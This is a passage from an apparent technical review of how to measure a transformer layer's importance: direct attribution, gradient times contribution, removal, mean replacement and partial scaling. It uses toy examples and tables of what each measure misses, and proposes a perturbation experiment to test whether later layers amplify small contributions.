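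Generating text adds another source of error. The altered and original models agreed most on the first token after the prompt. Once they chose different tokens, they were continuing different texts, as in the paired runs of *Chaos in reason*. Multiple-choice tests avoid both problems because they compare only a few fixed options at a single step. The model often picks the same option even when its probabilities for other tokens have changed a lot.

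Hinostroza and colleagues mostly measure accuracy on multiple-choice tests. This is a weakness because a layer that seems irrelevant on such a test may still be essential for writing text.

### What each measure captures

Most of the available measures can be described using one curve, $y(s)$, which is the logit when we multiply a layer's contribution by $s$ and let the later layers respond. The normal run gives $y(1)$, and removing the layer gives $y(0)$. Gradient times contribution, which multiplies the contribution by the derivative of the logit with respect to it, gives the slope at $s = 1$. Direct attribution gives the slope the curve would have if the later layers and the final divisor stayed fixed.

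Suppose the layer directly adds $s$ to the logit, and one later layer responds in one of three ways:

| What the later layer adds | Direct effect | Gradient times contribution | Loss from removal | Loss from shrinking by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\max(0,\ s - 0.8)$ | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| $2\max(0,\ 0.5 - s)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $-0.8s$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the later layer amplifies small changes, but removal understates this because the response stops once $s$ falls below 0.8. The second row shows a true backup, which appears only when the contribution is less than half its normal size. The third shows a standing opposition of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe. We can distinguish all three by shrinking the contribution by different amounts. Direct attribution does not distinguish them, and removal alone does not distinguish a backup from a strong opposition.

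Each measure therefore leaves something out:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length or cosine score | How far the layer moves or turns the stream | What the rest of the model does with the change |
| Direct attribution | The direct effect on each logit | All indirect effects |
| Gradient times contribution | Direct and indirect effects of a very small change | Thresholds, backups and other responses to larger changes |
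| Removal | The total effect of deleting the layer | Whether the damage comes from lost information or an unnatural state, and how much later layers compensated |
| Replacement by an average | The total effect of what varies between texts | Anything the layer adds to every text |
| Replacement by another prompt's contribution | The total effect of what differs between two texts | Anything the two texts share; the result also depends on the prompt chosen |
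| Partial scaling | How the effect grows with the size of the change | The effect of complete removal, unless the scale goes down to zero |

The gradient-based estimate in the pruning comparison is related to gradient times contribution, but it adds up absolute values over individual weights, so opposing effects never cancel. Its poor result is therefore only weak evidence against gradient times contribution. Replacing a contribution with one from another prompt gives noisy results, which is why McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts. Replacing it with an average can give later layers a value they never normally receive. For example, if a layer adds either 10 or −10 depending on the text, the average is 0.

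### A test for amplification

None of these measures alone shows whether later layers amplify a small contribution. A direct test would follow a small change through the model:

1. Run the model normally on a text and record the stream $h_k$ at every layer and the logits.
2. Run it again with one layer's contribution $c_l$ multiplied by $1 - \varepsilon$, for example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The initial change is $\delta_{l+1} = -\varepsilon c_l$.
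3. After every later layer, measure the difference $\delta_k$ from the normal run and calculate the absolute and relative gain.
4. Repeat the second run with every later layer's contribution frozen at its normal value. The difference in the stream then stays the same, so the absolute gain is exactly one, and the change in the logits is the direct effect.
5. Repeat all this with larger values of $\varepsilon$, up to complete removal at $\varepsilon = 1$.

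If the relative gain rises well above one and the mediated fraction is close to one, later layers have amplified the contribution. Both results are needed, because a change can grow in directions that do not affect the output, and later layers can pass a contribution on without enlarging it.

Hinostroza and colleagues built a three-layer network for their theorem. Shrinking the second layer's contribution by 5 per cent lowers the correct logit by 5.05, compared with 0.05 when the third layer is frozen.

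The larger values of $\varepsilon$ matter because of activation plateaus. Later layers may damp a 5 per cent change to a layer's output, while removing the layer completely pushes the stream across a plateau boundary. The layer would then be essential even though the small change showed only damping. The experiment should also measure the stream at later tokens, since attention can spread a change to them. The model should run in 32-bit arithmetic, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, so that rounding errors do not obscure the smallest changes.

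Comparing the layer's removal with a control change of the same size can show whether the layer's content matters or only the size of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model. One of its controls keeps the size of every entry of the change but flips signs, which destroys the content. The study found that the way the rest of the model compensated depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

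No published study seems to have run the whole test on a language model. Csordás and colleagues did not calculate the gain. Patrawala and colleagues scaled whole contributions in small steps, but measured only the direction of the next layer's response.

The test would not take much compute. For a 32-layer model and four values of $\varepsilon$, each text needs 256 altered runs and one normal run. That is similar to the 228 evaluations needed to remove eight layers one at a time, using measured accuracy to choose each layer. A few hundred texts might be enough to compare the layers.
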